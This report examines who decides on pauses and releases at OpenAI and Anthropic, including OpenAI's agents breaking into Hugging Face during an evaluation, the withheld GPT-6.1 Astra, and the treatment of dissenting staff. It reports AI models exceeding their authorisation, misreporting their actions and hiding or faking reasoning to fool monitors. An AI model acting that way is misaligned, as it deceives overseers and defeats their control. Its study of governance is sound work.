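| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to check on its own data | OpenAI still does not know |
| 19–20 July | An alert, then further evidence, points to OpenAI's agents | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI accepts responsibility | The public |

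Sixty-eight days passed between the first known probing and the day OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. The decision on 27 June to let the evaluation run came 14 days before the break-in. The on-call staff had an alert, had traced its cause and could have stopped the evaluation, so executives did not overrule a safety team in this case. The accounts of OpenAI's report mention no objection to the decision.

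A warning from one team may have meant little to another. Rosenbacke and colleagues report a UN scientific panel's finding that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Four anonymous sources also told Reuters that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, producing more data than employees could keep up with, according to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Aghion and Tirole's point about overload applies to the people on call as well as to directors, since a power to stop is of little use to someone who has no time to see why it is needed.

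According to the same Reuters report, the two companies first discussed the hack around 20 July, three days after the date the table gives for OpenAI's first contact. The accounts can both be true if the earlier contact concerned only OpenAI's data. OpenAI said the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not reply when asked what they were.

Almost all the evidence about the decision of 27 June comes from OpenAI. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, analysed the attack independently and received about 1,300 agent transcripts. But OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, so the period they reviewed began ten days after staff let the evaluation continue. OpenAI's account is incomplete but credible, because the company was admitting a mistake when it conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. An outside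 reviewer could have asked what the on-call staff knew about what happened in May, whom they consulted, and what downsides a halt would have had for them.

### The pauses after the break-in

The halt clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework depended on how capable a model was, so an escape by agents did not in itself trigger it. OpenAI still paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters immediately after the incident, wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer.

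OpenAI separately paused some work with Astra, its next model, which it says took no part in the attack. On 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. The next day it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. The pause came before any known incident involving Astra, but only 17 days after OpenAI had accepted responsibility for one involving other models. It is hard to know whether the company would have been as cautious without that experience.

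OpenAI's conduct partly matched the framework. The halt clause covered further development of a Critical model until suitable safeguards had been specified, but OpenAI let work continue if it met the new controls. On 28 August, it restarted the large training run intended for future versions of Astra. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. There was therefore no period in which OpenAI had formally classed Astra as Critical but publicly lacked the safeguards. This record would be the same whether the company had complied fully by preparing early or had delayed the classification until its safeguards were ready.

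OpenAI's announcements attribute all of these decisions to "we". They do not specify whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended a pause, whether executives followed its advice or went further, or whether the board's safety committee intervened. They also record no objections from staff who wanted a longer pause or no pause.

The new rule for emergencies is clearer about who must act. If monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the on-call staff let the evaluation run because they judged that it did not need to stop. If the new rule had applied to that alert, they would have had to show that it was safe to continue.

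Such a rule can still fail if staff are quick to declare alarms false. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard an authority to stop as only a claim until someone has used or tested it, and they ask companies to have it tested under independent observation. An observer could easily run a drill by triggering a realistic alert without warning and timing the response.

In late September OpenAI temporarily halted training of its top models on tasks involving external tools. Like the summer's pauses, this halt came after trouble had begun. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* describes it as a response to recent security concerns.

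### GPT-6 Astra: a release with conditions

OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient under the framework, then gave a small group of testers the first access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. Wider access for defensive work would follow through its Daybreak Blue programme. Other customers would get a more restricted model, and OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

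OpenAI supported its conclusion with its own test results. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not announce what refusal rate would have been too low for release, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

Published descriptions differ on who could have refused the release. AI News, summarising the 2025 framework, reports that OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, whereas TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli* describes the board's safety committee as the final check, able to approve or reject new systems. OpenAI's announcement does not mention what the committee did about Astra.

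The US government also reviewed the model before release. Altman confirmed that OpenAI took part voluntarily, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. Such reviews can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days, but the White House has not published the framework for them. In that report, Altman called the process productive but did not name a change that OpenAI made because of it.

A measure that records only whether a company launched a model would miss how OpenAI released Astra. The company delayed parts of the work for several weeks, then launched with narrower access than it eventually intended. If a safety body asked for those limits, it influenced the release without refusing it, but if executives proposed them, the safety body may have had nothing to add. A dated record of the safety body's recommendation and the final terms would show which happened.

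### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release withheld

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorised without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

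This is the clearest case of a company stopping a release because of test results, before customers had the model. It came at an awkward time, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. OpenAI gave up less commercially than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra was already available, the company had added two other GPT-6 models the week before, and a spokesperson promised more soon.

The evidence comes from a named official directly responsible for the subject, which is better than an unsigned company post. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than the previous one in two safety evaluations, but the newspaper's report did not identify them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, so outsiders cannot check the result. Jain's public role does not establish that the safety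 systems team made the decision. The team may have refused the release or advised executives who agreed. These reports do not indicate that anyone at OpenAI argued for launching the model, so it is unknown what would have happened if the chief executive had wanted to launch it.

The decision also applied to release, which is only one way of using a model. Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but has an "extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. Its bar for internal deployment could therefore be lower. By contrast, Anthropic told Axios in November that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, Daily Sabah reported.

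### Anthropic's delay

Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. Some employees thought their companies could fix the problems with unreleased models, while others wanted training to stop. Some feared that executives would put profit first. According to Business Today, Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back releases even at a commercial cost, and that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to strengthen security.

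Since Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause, such a delay may go further than its rules require. But the company's statement, as reported, doesn't say when the delay began, how long it lasted or who decided on it. The statement may refer to the delay Amodei announced around the same time, or to a separate one. The anonymous objections and the delay both concern security, but no evidence connects them. Anthropic may have delayed because staff objected, or it may have made the decision before they objected.

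### Safety bodies, executives and timing

The table shows who made each decision and when. "Company" means the announcements attribute the decision to the company without naming a person or body.

| Decision | Who made it | Timing | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissing Altman, 2023 | The board, which reversed it under pressure from staff | No AI incident involved | Sworn testimony |
| Exempting GPT-4 Turbo from review | Altman claimed that the legal department had | Before launch | Sworn testimony |
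| Launching GPT-4o, 2024 | Unidentified | After tests that staff called rushed | Anonymous staff and a company reply |
| Continuing the evaluation, 27 June 2026 | On-call staff | 14 days before the break-in | Company report |
| Pausing training, July and August 2026 | Company | After the break-in | Company statement |
| Pausing some Astra work, August 2026 | Company | Before any known incident with Astra | Company statement |
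| Restricting GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Company | Before release | Company statement |
| Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Company, with its head of safety systems giving the reasons | Before release | Named official |
| Delaying pretraining at Anthropic | Company | Unclear | Company statement |

The table contains no confirmed case of a safety body stopping a release that executives wanted. The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, but only if Jain's team could have imposed it. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership had the final say, so executives probably approved the 2026 pauses, whoever first proposed them. This is an inference from the rules, and testimony or internal records could overturn it.

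A pause is weaker evidence of restraint when it follows an incident. By late July OpenAI had a breach to repair, and by late August the Alabama attorney general had subpoenaed it. Many companies would pause in that position, whatever their governance. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra on the basis of internal tests took more restraint, though by then OpenAI was under much closer scrutiny than in June.

### Why the cases give no compliance rate

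Counting how often OpenAI followed its rules in these cases would not give a reliable compliance rate, mainly because the table leaves out an unknown number of launches. News coverage rarely includes launches that go smoothly after executives accept a safety team's advice, and it misses breaches that nobody reports. The table includes only three OpenAI launches, but Robinson alone oversaw safety reports for 12.

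Suppose a company made 50 release decisions, and outsiders could examine three and found one breach. The breach rate for all 50 could be anywhere from 2%, if the other 47 were proper, to 96%, if they were all breaches. A larger sample would help only if its cases were typical, and publicly known disputes are not typical. The GPT-4 Turbo testimony emerged because Musk sued. The Hugging Face case became public because the victim announced it, and OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found its own models' break-ins after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to scan roughly 141,000 evaluation transcripts.

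The cases are also not independent. The June alert, the training pauses and the tighter controls on Astra all happened within the same few months at one company, so counting them separately would count one chain of events several times. The rules also changed over the three years. The question with GPT-4 Turbo concerned a board shared with Microsoft, while Astra came under a capability threshold that OpenAI interpreted itself. A single compliance percentage would mix different obligations, including some that the company could change or decide did not apply.

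Even the number of breaches is uncertain. If the safety board reviewed GPT-4 Turbo after Murati checked with Kwon, the company may have followed its procedure despite what Altman told her. If nobody reviewed it, the launch was a breach unless the lawyers had approved an exemption, and Murati's testimony contradicts the claim that they had. To classify the GPT-4o release, a rater would first have to decide whether a rushed test counts as a test.

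## What happened to employees who objected?

Few known disputes over model releases include a recorded objection from staff. But employees of AI companies have often objected in public, and journalists have reported what happened to them. Many were objecting to something other than a model's release, such as advertising or military contracts. Those cases are weak evidence about AI safety, but employees considering speaking up can learn from them what the consequences might be.

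### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Kelsey Piper, a Vox reporter who had seen the agreement, as saying that it bound people for life and that even admitting it existed was a violation. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. For many people, these shares were probably worth millions of dollars.

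Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign when he resigned in April 2024. He said his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance*, a reprint from the New York Times. He had already objected internally in 2023, when he told Sam Altman that the company should "pivot to safety" and put more of its effort into guarding against risks. By Kokotajlo's account, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed.

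OpenAI withdrew the threat about a week after Vox first reported on the agreements. In a 23 May memo seen by CNBC, the company told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also apologised, promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, and released former employees from the clauses they had signed unless the clauses also bound OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had released "a majority" of past employees, which implies that some remained bound.

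The text of OpenAI's contract is better evidence of pressure on staff than the number of people who lost money. The threat to cancel equity could keep people quiet for life even if OpenAI never acted on it, in which case a researcher who counted only punishments would have found none. The ban on mentioning the agreement also helped to hide the threat.

Altman said he had not known about the equity provision and should have. Vox then obtained leaked company documents. Business Insider reported that one of them, dated 10 April 2023, had Altman's signature. Gizmodo reported that other senior executives had also signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. The signature doesn't prove that Altman had read the clause or remembered it a year later. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in an April 2025 court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how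 much he knew of the company's practices (Fortune, 2025). Markov made the accusation under his own name, but by then he worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

The agreements also raised the question of whether staff could talk to the government. Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter of 1 July 2024 on behalf of one or more anonymous whistleblowers who wanted the SEC to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting concerns to regulators. A month later, Senator Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI how many requests it had received since 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had approved each one. A low number would have been hard to interpret, because an employee who fears the company is unlikely to ask its permission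 to report it.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 12 days after OpenAI's memo, Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They argued that current and former employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, since governments did not yet oversee them effectively. They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

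1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
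4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth demand came with a concession. Once an adequate anonymous process existed, the signatories accepted that staff should try it first.

OpenAI replied that it already had ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. This met only part of the second demand, because the signatories wanted a way to reach people outside the company too. OpenAI had largely conceded the first demand before the signatories published it. It has not accepted the fourth, since its current policy still treats media leaks as misconduct.

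Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. All four who still worked there signed anonymously, while five of the seven who had left signed by name. Kokotajlo said that the current employees feared retaliation. That is plausible, but people with a job to lose may be cautious even at a tolerant company. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while still working at one of the companies, and one signature is too little to show that DeepMind's staff felt safer.

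Juliette Powell of New York University, who has studied employee protests for years, told TechRepublic that open letters from staff have little effect without public support. She thought pressure on boards or a refusal to invest might work better. The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements fits her view, because the company backed down after press reports and before the letter appeared.

Another objection that spring was about resources. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team on long-term AI risks with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A person familiar with the matter told CNBC that OpenAI disbanded the team within days of his resignation. When the company set up the team a year earlier, it had promised 20% of its computing power over four years. Leike and Sutskever did not sign the letter, but the New York Times reported that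 their departures prompted others to speak out.

### Two dismissals and a memoir

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president of product policy, disputes the company's reason for dismissing her, calling the allegation that she discriminated against a male colleague "absolutely false". She had reportedly opposed ChatGPT's erotica feature, but OpenAI said her departure "was not related to any issue she raised". Although both sides have spoken on the record about the dismissal, the evidence that she opposed the feature comes from the Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

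The order of events can't settle who is right. Altman announced the adult mode in October 2025 and she lost her job in early January 2026, but an employee can object to a product and also face a well-founded complaint about something else. The sources told the newspaper that an advisory council on well-being had also asked OpenAI to reconsider the feature, so she was probably not alone in opposing it. An investigator would want to see the discrimination complaint, the date the company received it, and how OpenAI had treated other managers who faced similar complaints. The case is relevant to release authority because she objected to a planned launch, but it has little to do with severe risks such as the mass casualties that OpenAI's safety framework covers.

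A former Google DeepMind engineer is also disputing their dismissal, in a UK employment tribunal. The engineer, who has not made their name public, used internal forums, emails and flyers to criticise Google's sale of technology to the Israeli military. In February 2025, Google had dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons and surveillance, and several hundred employees petitioned the company to restore it. According to Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026), the engineer helped to organise the petition, and meetings with human resources then left them with the strong impression that Google discouraged such criticism. Google dismissed the engineer after they distributed more flyers and posters.

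Foxglove, a campaign group for technology workers, supports the engineer and gives their account. Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* includes Google's reply that the account "does not accurately reflect the facts". Google also said that it would not dismiss anyone for sharing opinions or debating constructively "in line with" its policies. Because of that qualification, it is unclear whether Google thought the flyers broke a rule. Foxglove gives the date as October 2025, but Computer Weekly gives it as September.

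The engineer claims unfair dismissal, discrimination on grounds of belief, and whistleblowing detriment, meaning that Google treated the engineer badly for reporting wrongdoing. To support the last claim, the engineer argues that Google was breaching a legal obligation to prevent genocide, which presents the objection as a report of a breach rather than a disagreement about customers. A ruling could clarify how far British law protects AI staff who object to their employer's contracts, but the tribunal will not consider whether any model was safe to release.

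DeepMind's staff have also objected collectively. In May 2026, UK employees asked Google to recognise two unions, partly to end military use of its technology. At DeepMind, 98% of one union's members voted in favour, but that figure excludes staff who had not joined. More than 600 Google employees also opposed the company's decision to let the US Department of Defense use its models for classified work.

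The Meta case has the least to do with AI. Meta has stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement in arbitration. Whether she broke the contract is separate from whether her criticisms are accurate, and neither question concerns a decision about a model. But the case shows that Meta will enforce such an agreement against a former employee, whereas OpenAI says it never enforced one by taking equity. An AI researcher at Meta could reasonably consider that before criticising a launch.

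### Resignations in 2026

Zoë Hitzig, one of two researchers who announced their resignations within days of each other in February, left OpenAI and explained why in a New York Times essay. Scripps News reports that she objected to the company's plans to explore advertising in ChatGPT. Users had confided medical fears and relationship troubles to the chatbot, and she thought an advertising business would give OpenAI a reason to manipulate them in ways nobody could yet understand or prevent.

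Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in a letter posted on X that "the world is in peril". He referred to broad risks from AI and said he had found it difficult to ensure that an organisation's principles truly guided its actions. Scripps News does not report that he named any decision he wanted Anthropic to change. Sharma's job was closer to AI safety than the subject of Hitzig's complaint was, but her complaint would be easier to check because outsiders can see whether OpenAI sells advertising.

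Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew a much larger response. One colleague wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times. Another wrote approvingly that Coxon had taken the group chat public. Coxon said his decision was gradual and emotional, and that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in had increased his concern. The messages suggest that Anthropic's staff could discuss such fears among themselves, but they don't show whether anyone had raised the fears formally or, if so, what answer they got.

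Other employees then spoke under their own names and kept their jobs. They included Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind, who wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Hubinger posted on the Tuesday and Kirsch on the Friday, both before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made such views safe to express by publishing an essay on the Saturday that called for slower development.

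In the same week, Altman told an employee meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, two people who attended told the newspaper. Staff at several companies had been discussing the risks since July, and six people said that workers were now urging executives to pause, so the two executives' statements may not have been due to Coxon alone. Two people also said the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed on a pause among themselves. Staff pressure may have influenced the executives' statements but not the companies' actions.

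Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, gave another reason for the earlier silence. He said people had been "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist". If he is right, a rule against retaliation would not have been enough to get them to speak, because they feared their colleagues' opinion more than dismissal. But Leahy was describing other people's motives from outside the companies.

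### The letter that companies endorsed

More than 1,100 employees signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. That is about 85 times as many as signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024, but dissent didn't necessarily grow by that much. The Right to Warn signatories were making demands of their employers, and about half of them hid their names. An employee who signs a letter that the employer endorses takes much less risk and may not disagree with the employer at all.

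The endorsement could mean that staff had persuaded their companies, or that executives already held the same view and welcomed the support. To tell which, a researcher would need to know when employees first asked for the change and when their company first agreed to it. The two companies' later conduct matters more than either date, because an endorsement requires little of a company unless it then delays something it had planned to do.

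### Staff concern about unreleased models

The disagreement over unreleased models that Axios reported in November was partly about whether companies should stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Mills's sources told her that internal models had become difficult or even impossible to control in tests. Some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning, or written a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

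All of the two dozen or more sources were anonymous. That is a large number for an anonymous report, and it makes it unlikely that one disgruntled employee invented the story. However, Mills describes them as people familiar with the internal debates, and some were outside the two companies, so the number of sources is not a count of worried employees. It also doesn't show how many staff disagreed, and journalists looking into safety concerns are more likely to hear from people who have them.

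Executives publicly expressed some of the same fears. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and Altman called the proposal the company's most important publication "in awhile". The disagreement was partly about whether executives would act on what they said. Several employees thought their leaders had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

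Measuring only who has authority over releases would be misleading if companies kept their models internal. A company that released nothing but used every new model for its own research would look extremely cautious, even if its staff objected to that use.

### What public dissent and silence can mean

Public objections are easy to count but hard to interpret. Suppose N employees are worried about a decision, a share r of them get a satisfactory answer internally, and a share s of the rest are willing to object publicly. The number of public objections is then N × (1 − r) × s. The table applies this formula to four invented companies, each with 100 worried employees.

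| Company | Satisfied by an internal answer (r) | Willing to speak, among the rest (s) | Public objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 10 |
| B | 0% | 10% | 10 |
| C | 100% | Does not apply | 0 |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Company A handles most concerns well, and half of the employees who remain unhappy feel free to speak. Company B ignores every concern and frightens most of the employees who raise them, yet an outsider would count ten objections at each company. An outsider would see no objections at C or D, though staff are satisfied at one and afraid at the other. The number of worried staff, N, also varies between companies. A company that builds more dangerous models may have more worried staff, and so more public objections, even if it treats them better than its rivals do.

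Outsiders can learn more from how employees object, including whether they use their names, than from how many do. In 2024 no current OpenAI employee signed the Right to Warn letter openly, but in September 2026 Steele spoke under her own name. Staff may have become less afraid, but Steele was talking about AI companies in general, which is less risky than criticising one's own. Two months later, the employees who discussed unreleased models and their own executives with Mills did so anonymously. Fear could explain this, and so could an ordinary duty to keep product information confidential.

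If an employee complains internally, gets no answer and then writes to a newspaper, that is evidence that the internal channel failed. Kokotajlo's own account fits this pattern. The press reports don't establish whether Coxon, Hitzig and Sharma formally objected internally first, so their resignations don't show how well internal channels work.

### A coding rule for each event

Researchers can avoid guessing at motives by recording the same five facts about every event. Where evidence is missing, they should write "not known" rather than "none", which would overstate what they know.

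| Field | What to record | Rule for doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | The decision or risk the person objected to | Use "severe AI risk" only for possible severe harm from AI models; keep product, business and military issues separate |
| Channel | Each route the person used, in order: internal, regulator or court, public | Do not assume an internal objection because a public one followed |
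| Response | What the company said or changed about the issue | Date it, and do not credit the objection with a change unless evidence links them |
| Consequence | What happened to the person | Use "retaliation" only if the company admits it or a court or tribunal finds it; otherwise give both sides' reasons |
| Evidence | Sworn testimony, company statement, named witness or anonymous report; note any contract or ruling | Judge each field separately |

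Applied to the main events, the rule gives these results.

| Event | Issue | Channel | Response | Consequence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2023–24 | Severe AI risk | Internal, then public | Altman claimed to agree; little changed | Resigned and risked his equity | Named witness; company statement on equity |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | Severe AI risk; treatment of critics | Public | OpenAI cited its existing channels | Not known | Seven named and six anonymous signatories |
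| DeepMind engineer, 2025 | Military use | Internal, then tribunal | Discouraged criticism, by the engineer's account | Dismissed; reason disputed | Legal claim and company denial |
| Beiermeister, 2026 | Planned ChatGPT feature | Internal | Not known | Dismissed; reason disputed | Anonymous on her objection; both sides on the dismissal |
| Wynn-Williams | Memoir critical of Meta | Public | Meta enforced an agreement | Cannot promote the book | Arbitration ruling |
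| Hitzig, 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | Public | Not known | Resigned | Named witness |
| Sharma, 2026 | Broad risks; company values | Public | Not known | Resigned | Named witness |
| Coxon, 2026 | Severe AI risk | Public | Executives called for slower development | Resigned | Named witness; anonymous colleagues |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Pace of development | Public | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it | Not known | Open letter |
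| Concern over unreleased models, 2026 | Severe AI risk | Internal debate, then press | OpenAI cited new requirements, Anthropic a delay | Not known | Anonymous report; company statements |

Only Beiermeister objected to a specific launch, that of a feature in an existing product. The table has no example of someone who opposed the release of a new frontier model. The anonymous employees who complained about GPT-4o come closer, but they spoke after the launch, and nobody has reported what happened to them.

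Raters have to grade the evidence field separately for each fact. Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister, but it is far less certain that her objection caused the dismissal. A single high grade for the whole case would make retaliation look better established than it is.

Raters also need to decide what counts as one event. Coxon, Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch all spoke in the same week, and some of them were responding to the first. Counting four separate objections would exaggerate the amount of independent evidence, but counting one would hide that people at three companies were willing to speak. Raters should instead record each person and mark the four as linked. An open letter should count as one event, with the number of signatories and the share who gave their names also recorded. Otherwise, 1,100 signatures on a letter that companies endorsed would far outnumber the dismissals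 in the data.

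## How can dissent be measured inside a company?

Outsiders see only the objections that become public. A company can also ask all its staff whether they feel able to object, count the reports made through its reporting channels, and search its files for objections raised before a decision. AI companies publish almost none of this information. The best-documented example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors. It has surveyed its staff about dissent since the 1990s and keeps written records of their formal objections.

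### Survey questions about speaking up

Most surveys of dissent start from psychological safety, which the management researcher Amy Edmondson defined in 1999 as team members' shared belief that their team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking". CREDITS's *Psychological Safety* (2023), a handout for research teams, reprints statements from her scale, such as "Members of this team are able to bring up problems and tough issues" and "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you". People mark how strongly they agree with each one.

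The seven-item version in the University of South Carolina's *Team Psychological Safety Assessment* scores each answer from 1 to 5 and reverses the scoring for negative statements, so that a higher score means a safer team. For example, strongly agreeing that members can bring up tough issues scores 5, but strongly agreeing that the team holds mistakes against people scores 1. Mixing positive and negative statements also helps identify people who tick the same box for every statement.

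Edmondson's statements are about the team, which limits their use for studying releases. Members of an evaluation team who trust one another could score close to the maximum even if none of them would dare contradict the chief executive. Detert and Burris, who study employee voice (whether people speak up at work), reworded the statements for individuals, as in "It is safe for me to speak up around here". This wording is better suited to studying releases, but "around here" still doesn't specify who is listening.

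A survey about release decisions should specify who would hear an objection and what it would be about. Staff could rate a statement such as "I could tell the executive who approves releases that a model is not ready without harming my career". The survey should also ask about their own experience, for example whether in the past year they had a serious concern about a model and kept it to themselves. An internal NRC study of reprisal, released with the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found that the agency's surveys of all staff had asked about the climate for raising concerns but never whether employees believed they had suffered reprisal.

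The NRC's results show that the wording matters a great deal. The last row comes from a different survey, which the federal government runs every year.

| What staff agreed with | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe to speak up at the NRC | 45% (1998) | 77% (2015) |
| People can speak the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 37% (2002) | 64% (2015) |
| Management actively seeks to detect and prevent retaliation | 57% (2012) | 49% (2015) |
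| Staff can raise concerns or different opinions without fear of negative consequences | 65% (2016) | 69% (2017) |

In 2015, the same NRC employees gave answers 13 points apart depending on whether the statement was about speaking up in general or to superiors. The NRC would have passed the Future of Life Institute's 70% benchmark on the first statement and failed it on the second. Confidence in management's efforts against retaliation fell between 2012 and 2015, so a company that reported only its highest-scoring question could hide a decline.

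No survey of this kind appears to be public for any leading AI company. AIWI has interviewed current and former insiders and reports that many of them did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. It does not say how many people it interviewed, and those willing to talk to a whistleblowing organisation may be unusually worried.

### Small teams and missing answers

Staff are more likely to answer honestly if nobody can trace the answers to them, which is hard to guarantee in a small team. Suppose a company publishes that 9 of the 12 people in a department feel safe to object, and that all 8 of the department's engineers do. Anyone can then work out that only one of the other four does. If those four are the evaluation team, their manager might well guess who gave which answer.

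Companies usually deal with this by withholding results for groups below a minimum size, such as ten. This may remove the figures most relevant to a release. When the NRC published its reprisal study, it blacked out the response rates and answers of employees who had filed formal objections, because there were so few of them and some of their names were already public. An outside researcher can avoid some of this loss by seeing the individual answers but publishing only a broad finding.

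Survey results are also uncertain when some people don't reply. Suppose 100 employees receive a survey, 60 reply, and 42 of those (70%) say that they can raise concerns without fear. If all 40 who did not reply are afraid, the true share is 42%, and if none of them is, it is 82%. With 90 replies and the same 70% agreement, the range narrows to between 63% and 73%. Researchers cannot assume that people who don't reply resemble those who do, because fear of the employer is one reason not to reply. The NRC noticed falling response rates in several of its surveys and thought staff might be dissatisfied with how management had responded to earlier surveys.

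"Don't know" answers need the same care. In 2015, 49% of NRC staff thought management actively sought to prevent retaliation, and 36% didn't know. Leaving out those who didn't know would raise the 49% to 77%.

### Asking indirectly: a list experiment

Employees may give guarded answers even in an anonymous survey, since they often have only the employer's word that it is anonymous. A list experiment can estimate how many employees hold a view or have done something without any individual having to admit it.

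The researcher divides the staff at random into two groups. People in the first group see four harmless statements, such as "I cycled to work this week", and report how many are true of them, but not which. The second group does the same with a fifth statement added: "In the past year I kept quiet about a safety concern because I feared the consequences." Because the groups are random, the harmless statements should add about the same amount to each group's average count, so the difference between the averages estimates the share of staff for whom the fifth statement is true.

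If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, the estimate is 2.2 − 1.9 = 0.3, or 30% of staff. The harmless statements add a lot of random variation, which makes this estimate less precise. Suppose each group has 100 people and the answers have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the difference is √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.14, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 58%. With 1,000 people in each group, it runs from about 21% to 39%. Asking 200 people directly would give a margin of only about six points either way, but the result would be badly wrong if frightened people denied being frightened.

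A list experiment could therefore work across a company with several thousand employees, but not within a safety team of 30. The researcher also has to choose four harmless statements that few people would agree with in full, because anyone who answers "five" has admitted to agreeing with the sensitive statement. The method fails if the sensitive statement alarms people so much that they understate their total.

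### What reporting figures measure

The second kind of measurement uses data that a company with a reporting channel already has. It needs no sample, but it covers only the people who chose to report.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | Reports in a year, divided by staff, times 100 | Fear can lower it as much as good conduct does |
| Share anonymous | Anonymous reports divided by all reports | It may fall because staff trust the company more, or because they doubt that the channel is anonymous |
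| Time to reply | Median days from a report to the first real answer | Leaving out unanswered reports hides the longest delays |
| Share upheld | Reports that investigators confirmed, divided by all completed cases | A concern about a lawful release may leave nothing to confirm |
| Retaliation claims | Claims divided by the number of people who reported | Someone who has suffered for one report may not risk another |

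A company with 1,600 employees that receives 24 reports in a year has a rate of 1.5 reports per 100 employees. That figure means little without a breakdown by subject, because 23 of the reports might be about expenses and one about a model. The company should also count several complaints about the same launch as separate reports but a single issue.

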